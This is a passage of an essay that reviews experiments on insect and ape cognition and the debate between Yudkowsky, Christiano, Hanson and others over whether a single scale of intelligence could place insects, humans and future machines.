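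Keijzer also found that specialists on digger wasps had come to see the repetition as part of adaptive behaviour. Starting again after an interruption can be sensible, as when pilots restart a checklist. But a wasp that stops inspecting after the third attempt need not have understood anything, because many animals stop responding to an event that keeps recurring. The full record undermines the story as proof that insects are automata. To find out what insects can do, experimenters had to set them problems that no inherited routine could solve.

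### Same and different

Sameness makes a good test because it doesn't depend on what the things being compared look like. An animal that has only learned to link blue with food will fail when the colours change. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze for sugar water. Each bee passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, and then chose between a blue disc and a yellow one in the two arms. The reward was behind the disc that matched the sample. The sample and the reward's position both varied, so a bee could not succeed by favouring one colour or one side.

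*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes an experiment in which bees were trained to choose the colour that matched a sample. After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, vertical or horizontal, that were new to the bees. The bees chose the stripes that matched the new sample. Bees trained on stripes could also match colours, and bees transferred the rule between smells and colours. In a separate task, bees learned to choose the option that differed from the sample. Later experimenters used the same method to test whether bees could match pictures by the number of items in them. The bees could match two and three items but became unreliable at four.

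Sceptics suggested that the bees were just showing flower constancy, a forager's habit of staying with a kind of flower that has rewarded it. Giurfa answers that constancy depends on reward, and the sample at the entrance never carried any. Nor would constancy lead a bee to choose the option that was different. This seems to answer that objection well, but bees could pass the test in other simple ways. They remember the sample for about five seconds. A circuit that detected which option the bee had just seen could solve both tasks, by steering the bee towards the familiar option in one and away from it in the other.

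Giurfa describes a simulated network, modelled on the mushroom bodies, that does as well as real bees on both tasks. According to *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, researchers had usually tied this ability to the neocortex of mammals and comparable regions in birds, neither of which bees have. The result could mean that a small circuit is enough for an abstract concept, or that passing the test does not require one. Giurfa takes the first view, but uses "concept" for whatever lets an animal apply a learned relation to new things, "irrespective of the nature of their conceptual knowledge". In that sense bees clearly have concepts. The maze experiments don't show whether a bee can do anything else with sameness, such as notice that two routes are the same length or that two smells are the same in only one respect.

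### Zero and other numbers

In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues showed bees pairs of pictures containing one to six shapes. They rewarded some bees for choosing the picture with more shapes and others for choosing the one with fewer, and gave them bitter quinine for wrong choices. Then they offered bees from the "fewer" group a single shape and a blank picture. According to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*, the bees flew to the blank 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They appeared to rank zero below one, which small children find hard.

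Bees have also learned something like arithmetic. *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), an interview published by Apimondia, the international beekeepers' federation, describes a task in which blue meant "add one" and yellow meant "subtract one". After seeing two blue shapes, a bee had to choose three, and after seeing two yellow shapes, it had to choose one. The bees then applied these rules to shapes and numbers that were new to them.

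In all such pictures, the number of shapes rarely changes on its own. Six shapes usually have more total outline than two, cover a wider area and contain more switches between light and dark (a higher spatial frequency). A blank picture has the least of all three, so a bee that had learned to fly towards less outline would choose the blank over a single shape without any idea of number.

In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) tested this on 20 honeybees with the same kind of pictures Howard had used. Ten bees learned to choose the picture with more shapes, and ten the picture with fewer. Given new shapes, they followed the rule 71% of the time. The experimenters then offered them three shapes against two, but drew the two with more outline, a wider spread and a higher spatial frequency. Bees trained to choose "more"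 now tended to choose the two shapes, and bees trained to choose "fewer" the three. Only 37% of choices followed number. When both pictures had two shapes and only the other cues differed, the bees still had a clear preference.

MaBouDi and colleagues also built a simulated network of nine neurons. Seven respond to spatial frequency, one makes the decision, and one signals reward or punishment during training. The network has no means of representing number, yet it reproduces the bees' preference for the blank picture. In an earlier experiment by the same team, bees seemed to have learned to compare the sizes of shapes, but the order of their choices showed that they had switched to a simpler strategy partway through, staying with a shape while it was rewarded and changing when it wasn't.

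Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues replied to the critics in *Stimuli that fit* (2026). Bees see much less fine detail than people do, so a computer analysis of a picture can include patterns that no bee could make out. The researchers recalculated the pictures' properties using only the spatial frequencies that bees can perceive. They concluded that spatial frequency does not drive the results and that honeybees really do process number. Howard and Giurfa co-wrote the paper, so they are defending their own experiments, but that is no reason to dismiss the calculation. Howard's university, Monash, said in a press statement titled *Bees pass the maths test* that the earlier criticisms "do not hold up".

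If the recalculation is right, it shows only that the nine-neuron model relies on a cue that bees cannot use in the way the model assumes. The 20 bees still chose against number when the experimenters set other cues, including outline and spread, against it. Anyone who thinks that bees trained on these pictures learn number has to explain why these bees did not. Perhaps they can use number but use an easier cue when one is available. People do this too when they compare two supermarket queues by length instead of counting the people in them.

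A different kind of test avoids part of the problem. In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line*, bees trained on one number then saw two identical pictures of another number, one on the left and one on the right. Which side they preferred depended on the number they had been trained on. Because the pictures were identical, the bees could not have chosen between them by comparing outlines.

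*Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) argues that counting may not be an advanced ability, because simulations show that very small circuits can support it. This makes it more plausible that bees can count, but it also makes counting weaker evidence of general intelligence. In the wild, bees seem to keep track of how many landmarks they pass on the way to food, which Apimondia's interview distinguishes from "full counting in an abstract sense".

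### Strings, balls and boxes

Bees that fly to a picture are doing much the same thing as when they visit flowers, which are coloured patterns with food in them. Moving objects is further from what they normally do. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put artificial blue flowers holding sugar water under a low transparent table, with a string attached to each. A bumblebee could reach the sugar water only by pulling the string.

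None of 291 bees pulled the string to get the flower out from under the table in a first five-minute attempt. Two of 25 untrained bees succeeded on a second attempt, after accidentally moving the string while trying to reach the flower. Researchers trained 40 bees in small steps, placing the flower a little further under the table each time. This took about five hours on average and worked for 23 of them. But 15 of 25 bees pulled the string themselves after watching from a transparent box while a trained bee did it ten times. In one colony the skill spread from a single trained bee to most of the foragers, some of which learned from bees that had themselves learned by watching.

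Bees can learn to haul in a flower by pulling a string, but they do not seem to understand what the string is for. When Alem and colleagues coiled the string so that the first tugs did not move the flower, untrained bees that had watched a demonstration failed. Bees seem to need to see the flower coming closer to keep pulling. The demonstration mostly taught them where to go, and they then learned to pull the string by trial and error.

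The following year Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform for a reward. Other bees watched a demonstrator move the farthest of three balls, the only one not glued down. When the watchers could move any of the three, they mostly moved the nearest, even if it was a different colour. They reached the same result with less effort, so they cannot have been copying the demonstrator's exact movements. This is probably the best evidence that a bee can pick up the goal of an action. A sceptic could reply that the watchers had learned only that balls and the centre of the platform were worth attention, and that they moved the nearest ball simply because they came to it first.

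In all these experiments, a few bees could solve the task alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, looked for a task that none could. They built a box with sugar water under a clear lid. A bee first had to push a blue tab, which brought no reward, to free a red tab, and then push the red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, although one pushed a blue tab all the way once.

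Even training bees to open the box was hard, because they readily pushed the red tab but ignored the blue one. The experimenters had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab and gradually remove it. Training each demonstrator took about two days. Then 15 untrained bees foraged alongside demonstrators for up to 13 hours, and 5 of them learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step. Bridges and colleagues argue that this challenges a common view that only people can learn from others what they could not work out for themselves.

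The result is impressive, but it may depend on the demonstrators' technique. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the two in a single movement. All five successful learners had watched squeezers, and none of the five bees paired with the other demonstrators learned the task. Squeezing almost turns two steps into one, so the first push comes very close to the reward. Learners also followed right behind the demonstrator, in effect squeezing through with it. Bridges and colleagues accept that ordinary association could explain the learning.

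Another, more basic difference from human culture is that the bees learned a solution that the experimenters had designed and taught to the first bee. People split the atom, which nobody could have done alone from scratch, by adding to what earlier people had discovered. The bees show that an insect can acquire a skill beyond what it would discover by itself, but not that a population of insects can build up such skills unaided. Bridges and colleagues note that bumblebees in temperate places may lack the opportunity to do so, because their colonies die out each year and the surviving queens may have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Honeybees and some tropical species, whose colonies last for years, would be better candidates.

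### What no insect has been shown to do

Some of the things insects have not been seen to do have never been tested. Bridges and colleagues admit that one bee in a million might solve the two-step box. Still, some human abilities are so far beyond anything insects have done in these experiments that better experiments seem unlikely to find them in insects.

The honeybee dance is the nearest thing insects have to language, and bees partly learn it from one another. But nobody has shown that an insect can combine signals freely to express whatever it has learned. A honeybee that has learned "choose the one that matches" for colours can apply the rule to stripes, but it has no known way to tell another bee the rule. The colour signs in the arithmetic experiment came from people, and the bees did not use them with each other afterwards. When Howard's experiment was published, only humans used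 a symbol for zero in calculation.

Insects can teach in a modest sense. In some species, an ant that knows the way to food or a new nest leads another there and waits when the follower falls behind. Nigel Franks and Tom Richardson argued in 2006 that this meets a standard definition of teaching, because the leader travels more slowly than it would alone and the follower learns the route. But the leader teaches only that particular route. No one has seen an insect teach anything abstract, such as a general method for finding routes, or correct a pupil that had misunderstood.

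Planning is the hardest of these abilities to judge from behaviour alone. Honeybee colonies store food months ahead for a winter that most summer workers will not live to see, but nothing suggests that any worker anticipates it. Natural selection can produce such preparation without foresight. In one study that Bridges and colleagues cite, bumblebees spent an average of just over eight days as foragers, so they would have little use for a plan that takes years. The two-step box is a better test because it required a plan lasting only a few seconds. Even trained demonstrators often pushed at the blocked red tab, with the sugar visible beneath it, before they turned back to move the blue one.

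## What made human thinking different from that of other animals

Apes lack most of the human abilities that insects lack. Chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, but no chimpanzee is known to have drawn a map, explained an illness by a cause it could not see, or taught another chimpanzee to do either. Our ancestors and theirs separated only a few million years ago, so whatever made the difference appeared quickly by evolutionary standards.

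The main explanations are that people have more neurons, that they can perform a mental operation other animals can't, and that they inherit knowledge built up by earlier people. Which one is right matters for AI because a machine can surpass us the way we surpassed apes only if further gains of the same kind are still possible.

### A larger primate brain

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as one would expect in a primate of our size. That count comes from a 2009 study by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, which concluded that ours is a primate brain scaled up in proportion. Biologists have often described the human brain as much larger than expected, but they were comparing us with mammals in general.

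A later paper from the same group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, reports that the human brain weighs what a primate brain with that many neurons should weigh. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely involved in thinking, has the expected share of our neurons, and some other primates have a larger share there. The human brain stands out only in its total number of neurons. People have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to the review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

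Primates also pack their neurons tightly. A minke whale's cortex weighs about twice as much as a person's, but *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports only 3.2 billion neurons in it, compared with about 16 billion in ours. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times our total. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. Bostrom's remark that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do is therefore misleading if the cortex is what matters. The scale explanation has to assume that it is, because total neuron count would predict that elephants are smarter than us.

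Goriely doubts the human figure because these counts come from few brains. Lent (2025) defends it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Humans have many more neurons than apes even if the true number is somewhat lower. If a gorilla has a third of 86 billion neurons, the lower average of 67 billion found in older women is still more than twice as many.

Researchers disagree more about the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an old measurement by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put this region at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports that Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons instead and found no relative expansion. Both findings could be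 right if neurons are more thinly spread in the human prefrontal cortex.

Counting brain cells doesn't show how they are connected. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks most of the difference between people and chimpanzees lies in how the brain is wired, or what he calls its algorithms. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so humans would probably have evolved in much less time if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early member of the human line, had been enough. But the delay may have had another cause. Neurons use a lot of energy, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits brain growth in other apes. Our ancestors may have needed a better diet before they could evolve bigger brains, whatever their algorithms were like.

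### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. They accept that many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as two things being alike, but they think only people can compare the relations themselves and keep track of the part each thing plays in them. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a bird looks nothing like a dog.

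Psychologists have often tested animals for this with a matching task. An animal might see two identical cups, then have to choose between two identical shoes and a pair consisting of a key and a spoon. The right choice is the shoes, because they are the same as each other, like the cups. If the animal first sees a cup and a ball, the right choice is the key and the spoon. Neither pair looks like the sample, so the animal seems to need to match one relation with another, whereas the honeybees in the Y-shaped maze only had to match one thing with another.

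Penn and colleagues describe how an animal could do the task without any idea of sameness, by judging how varied the sample is and picking whichever display is about as varied. A 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues suggests that baboons do this. Two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and both species could then do it with new icons.

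Entropy is one measure of variety. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so 16 different icons have 4 bits and 16 identical ones have none. Fagot's team then cut the sample to two icons. Two identical icons still have zero entropy, but two different ones have only 1 bit. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were identical, but did no better than chance when they were different. An animal that had been judging variety would make this mistake, because 1 bit of entropy is harder to distinguish from zero than 4 bits.

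Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed the task with only two objects in each pair. Penn and colleagues attribute this to a finer sense of variety. They may be right, but no success at this task could be evidence against their explanation, because an animal with a fine enough sense of variety would pass every version of the task.

Analogies such as the bird and the nest are a better test because the two things in each pair have different roles. As of 2008, the only evidence that an animal could solve them came from one chimpanzee, Sarah. Experimenters reported in 1981 that she judged a padlock to be related to a key as a tin can is to a can opener, but nobody had repeated the result. When other researchers retested Sarah on analogies between shapes, they found that she was counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of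 size and shading because both involved two changes.

Experiments with scale models have had similar results. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature soda can in a small model of an enclosure, then looked for the real can in the enclosure itself. When the hiding places looked alike and the chimpanzees could only use position to find the can, two of the seven did better than chance. The positions never changed between trials, so those two may have memorised which spot in the model went with which spot in the enclosure. Children can reason from a model to a room by the age of three.

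In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, one of the replies printed alongside Penn and colleagues' paper, Suddendorf (2008) attributes the apparent break between human and animal minds to the extinction of all our closest relatives. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, experimenters might find a series of small steps where they now see a gap. The overall difference would be just as large, but a single new mechanism would be a less likely explanation for it. Penn and colleagues also accept that evolution must have led from animal minds to human minds without a leap.

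In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) points out that nobody yet knows which experiences prepare a child for relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might go further. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) agrees that animals can't handle relations as people do, but asks whether our external symbol systems cause the difference. On that view, learning the word "same" helps a child think about relations in a way that baboons, which have no such word, can't.

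Penn and colleagues argue that the difference runs deeper than language or culture can explain. But every child in these comparisons with animals grew up among people who talk, and the animal with the most impressive record was trained to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". The experiments show a large difference between people and other animals as they normally grow up, but not how much of it would remain if a person grew up without other people.

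### What people learn from each other

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks most of what makes human thinking different comes from other people. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, quotes him as crediting our success to a "unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower". His best-known evidence is about people who had enough brainpower but lacked the knowledge they needed.

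In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. His expedition had food for years, fuel and a good library, according to a 2018 review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Ice trapped the expedition, and Franklin and 128 officers and crew died in a region where other people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers Burke and Wills crossed Australia but were stranded at Cooper's Creek on the way back. Henrich (2016), in a lecture also called *The Secret of Our Success*, explains that they could not fish or hunt there and lived for a time on fish from local people and a plant called nardoo. Both men died, but their companion King survived because local people took him in.

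These stories show that a human brain without the right knowledge can fail at things the locals do every day, but not that the brain contributes little. Franklin's men had only a few years to work out what Arctic peoples had learned over many generations, so their expedition was a poor test of what intelligence can do. King survived because people were willing to help him, but also because he could live as they did. A stranded chimpanzee would probably have gained much less from the same hosts.

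Comparisons of apes with small children test individual minds more directly. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gaze. This fits Henrich's account well, because small children seem to start with an advantage in learning from others and little else. But a child of two and a half cannot yet do most of what Penn and colleagues regard as distinctively human. If those abilities appear later for biological reasons, as adult teeth do, the children in the experiment were too young to show them.

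The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy proposed an extreme version of the cultural view. They imagined a child growing up alone on a desert island, an experiment nobody can run, and claimed that its adult cognitive skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much".

Even if culture explains so much, a small difference between brains could have had enormous results. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on what human evolution implies for AI, cites work by the biologists Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches an average of ten animals, including its inventor, before one gets it wrong. At 95% it reaches twenty, and at 99% a hundred. The longer a skill lasts, the more likely it is that someone will improve it. Past a certain accuracy,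 a population can add discoveries faster than it loses them, while a species just below that level would accumulate very few.

### What the explanations predict for AI

If scale made the difference, AI systems should keep gaining ability as developers enlarge them. A machine might then become far more capable than people without thinking in any new way. But adding neurons doesn't necessarily improve reasoning. An elephant has three times as many neurons as we do, and most of them are in a region that seems to add little to its reasoning. We also can't use neuron counts to predict how much a further tripling would add, since no animal has a cortex with three times as many neurons as ours.

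If Penn and colleagues are right, a machine might need more than size to surpass us as we surpass apes. It would need some further operation that we lack, and it is hard to say what that could be. Someone who can compare two relations can also compare two such comparisons, using pencil and paper when working memory runs out, so the next level of comparison doesn't obviously require anything new. Some writers conclude that people have already crossed the last threshold of this kind.

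If culture made the difference, AI systems have already received most of the benefit, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. To get further ahead, they would have to discover things faster than people do, or share discoveries better. Software has an advantage in sharing because it can be copied almost perfectly. But a group of machines that pooled its knowledge well would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a single mind far more intelligent than ours.

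Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same overall anatomy, yet people have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a modest change in a mind's design can bring a huge gain in what it can do. Evolution is also slow. By his arithmetic, a gene that improves an animal's fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population and, if it does spread, takes some 875 generations to spread through half a million animals. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from chimpanzees. If each change had to wait for the previous one, 300,000 generations would leave room for about 340. This limits the length of a chain of dependent improvements, but not the total number of improvements, because many genes can spread at once.

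Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If extra thinking had stopped being useful, a more efficient brain should have evolved to be smaller, doing the same work with less food. Instead, brains grew. He concludes that our ancestors were still benefiting substantially from more thought, and he sees no reason for those benefits to stop at the human level.

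In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues instead that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture, helped by language and by having hands free to use what one learned. Culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough to support it, and then large ones, so human dominance did not require a major change in the brain's architecture. Hanson expects future machines' abilities to come mainly from knowledge and computing power, and only a little from better architecture.

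Chimpanzees that live among people are a problem for this view. They are surrounded by human culture, and Sarah had far more teaching than most animals, but none has become a scientist. Hanson replies that chimpanzees seem clever enough for simple jobs in human society but fail at them because most animals refuse to take orders. That may explain their failure at simple jobs, but it explains Sarah's results on the analogy tests much less convincingly, because she was cooperating.

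Hanson's threshold also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. If a slight improvement in copying turned an ape into a species that could reach the Moon, then a small change in design did bring a huge gain. The remaining dispute is whether any more thresholds lie ahead. Yudkowsky considers whether learning to pool knowledge was a one-time gain, but replies that people may be barely past that threshold, since they can't copy skills directly from one brain to another. He is "extremely skeptical" that every big threshold is already behind us. His doubt is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a particular threshold that a machine could cross.

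*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's objection that evolution did not select for the ability to develop technology. Being slightly better at science would hardly have helped chimpanzees survive and reproduce, so a simple change that made them much better at it could have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers constantly look for ways to make their systems more useful, so they should find such changes early, while the effects are still small. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

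Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in writing. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees are of little use because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear plant takes chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ape evolved to do, yet human brains could do all of it, although evolution had selected them for things like chipping flint. He thinks this shows that some designs provide abilities in many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano can accept that such designs exist, but he claims that people who are deliberately looking for them will reach them through a series of weaker versions.

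*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides Christiano's argument into two claims. It gives a 50% probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% probability that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change. Both figures are openly guesses. The second is lower because researchers also overlook things, as when the field largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them. Developers also set a training goal and see what abilities it produces, rather than designing those abilities directly, so they might reward whatever is easy to measure and stumble on general ability much as evolution did.

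To make his case, Yudkowsky would have to show that the human advantage lies largely in how individuals think, and that similar gains are possible beyond the human level. To support a sudden jump, he would also have to show that developers are likely to reach one of those gains without first building useful weaker versions. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution is not evidence for such a jump. Hanson would have to show that the brain changes that let people absorb culture were minor, and that AI progress comes from many small improvements and more resources. Christiano needs evidence that usefulness rises steadily when people select for it.

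The help Claude now gives Anthropic's researchers is some evidence for Christiano's view, since it grew over many months and was valuable well before Claude could do the whole job. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he allowed in 2021 that shallower systems might do a wide range of work before anyone found a design that generalises as people do.

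## Whether insects, humans and machines fit on one scale

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how suddenly machines might pull ahead of people. Bostrom's beetle comparison is about how far ahead they might get, and it needs a scale that measures distance as well as order. The finishing places in a race show the order of the runners, but not whether the gap between first and second was the same as the gap between second and third.

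### One line from mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky draws such a scale in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. He writes that in everyday life people picture a line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On his own line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues a long way to the right. An insect would presumably go to the left of the mouse. He puts the village idiot and Einstein almost together because their brains have the same parts and differ, at most, by minor genetic "engine tweaks". When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

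Bostrom adopted the comparison from Yudkowsky, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. In a talk quoted by CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, Bostrom used it to forecast that AI might need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the least able person. It would then surpass the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

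That forecast depends on what distance along the line measures. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates how well a mind performs from how much effort it takes to build a machine that performs as well. Yudkowsky's evidence is about a third thing, how similar human brains are. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, accepts that Einstein and the least able person are close together compared with a man and a mouse, but denies that the step between them must therefore be quick to engineer. Researchers know less about whatever made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, because there are fewer Einsteins to study.

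Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares human brains to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair, since it already contains nearly all the design work that went into a fast one. Someone who builds a car from scratch and gets it to crawl does not have that design work to draw on. Harmful mutations could likewise make some people less able than others, however hard it is to design a better brain. Grace seems right that the similarity of human brains is not a good reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, although it may still do so.

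### How long machines took to cross the human range

The history of particular skills is more direct evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program played at about the level of a human beginner. No program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating. So programs spent about 49 years inside the human range and almost no time below it. The 49-year figure is approximate because the earliest ratings have no clear source.

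Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. Programs that play the video game StarCraft took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Progress was quickest in labelling photographs, where programs took only three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one (AI Impacts, 2020).

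Progress within these periods was sometimes sudden. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol within six months. Even so, these records are evidence against Bostrom's "few moments", at least for a machine that learns one skill.

These records are weaker evidence about general intelligence. Most of the cases are games, and the number of years AI took to cross the human range depends on how many people were working on the problem and how fast their computers were. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* acknowledges that a general AI might cross the range faster than these narrow systems did, if human-like intelligence benefits more from extra hardware than those systems' algorithms did. The records also cover only part of Yudkowsky's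 line. A mouse can't play chess, so the history of chess can't show whether the step from mouse to person is longer than the step from one person to another.

### The same chess record on two scales

Even within chess, the width of the human range depends on the units. Thorstad's chess argument uses Elo ratings, which put a more basic number, a player's strength, on a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies that strength, and the odds of beating a given opponent, by ten.

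Between 1957 and 2006 the best program's rating rose by about 2,100 points, or 43 points a year on average. If the rise was steady, strength doubled about every 2.8 years, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in strength, as Ord points out.

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558. People occupy three-quarters of the distance from the beginner to the program on the rating scale, so Hofstadter's objection is right on that scale. If the beginner is instead given a strength of 1, Carlsen's strength is about 160,000 and the program's is about 7.9 million. Every human player is then in the bottom 2% of the line, so Yudkowsky's drawing is right on the strength scale. These figures are rough because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents,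 but better data wouldn't settle which scale to use.

Measures of error have the same problem. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, describes tasks such as image recognition, where the human error rate stays fixed and the AI's tends to fall exponentially past it. Suppose an AI's error rate halves each year, falling from 8% to 1% in three years. Its accuracy rises from 92% to 99% and can never pass 100%. The average number of images it processes per mistake rises from 12.5 to 100 and has no upper limit. If the AI stopped making mistakes, this second measure would become infinite, even though the AI would only have become perfect at one task.

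Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of general AI ability. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's test. A system could achieve that and still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

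The size of a gap depends on the choice of units, but some properties do not. For example, if a quantity has a mathematical singularity, so does its logarithm.

### Counting neurons

Neuron counts avoid some of these difficulties, because a neuron is roughly the same sort of thing in a fly as in a person. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and a fruit fly's has 139,255, a ratio of about 600,000. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that a computer performing 10^15 operations a second could probably match what the human brain does, given the right software. On that estimate, a machine that exceeded the human brain's computing power by the same ratio would perform about 6 × 10^20 operations a second.

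The largest AI clusters of 2026 have about that much computing power. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training AI, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. With cooling and networking, each chip uses about 1,400 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre, the size several companies planned to open in 2026, could run about 700,000. Newer chips do more with the same power. If the ratio measured intelligence, companies would already own the hardware for the mind that Bostrom describes.

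The target depends heavily on the assumptions. Carlsmith thought that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second was plausible for the brain, which puts the machine between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^22. Starting from a honeybee instead of a fly lowers the central figure to about 10^20, while starting from a roundworm, which has 300 neurons, raises it to about 3 × 10^23.

Even with a precise figure, we wouldn't know how well the machine thought. Davis points out that nobody knows how brain size relates to intelligence across animals, because nobody has a useful measure of animal intelligence. In the comparisons we can make, ability doesn't rise consistently with the number of neurons. People have three times as many neurons as gorillas and far greater ability, but elephants have three times as many as people and no greater ability.

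More parts may also add surprisingly little intelligence. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that intelligence may run into "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. For example, a typical chess position allows about 30 legal moves, so a program that checks every line of play needs 30 times as much computing for each extra move it looks ahead. With 600,000 times as much computing, it would look less than four moves further ahead. Good chess programs do better by ignoring most lines, an improvement in design that a count of operations doesn't measure.

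### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure what a mind achieves, whatever it consists of. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which could be a beetle, a person or a program, and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, meaning a set of rules that a computer can run and that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 30-bit one about a billionth. The Σ adds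 up the weighted rewards over all such environments, of which there are infinitely many.

The formula puts beetles, people and machines on one scale, but nobody can calculate the scores. It requires an infinite sum, and no program can compute K for every environment. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and produce an environment with a K above a million bits. But if that longer program were only 5,000 bits long, the environment's K would be at most 5,000, which is a contradiction. Researchers can estimate scores from a sample of environments, but they have to choose the sample.

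The weights are also partly a matter of choice, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Chess is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it. Changing the language can alter K by only a limited number of bits, but a change of 20 bits alters a weight a millionfold. Hutter and Jan Leike concluded in 2015 that this makes the scores entirely subjective.

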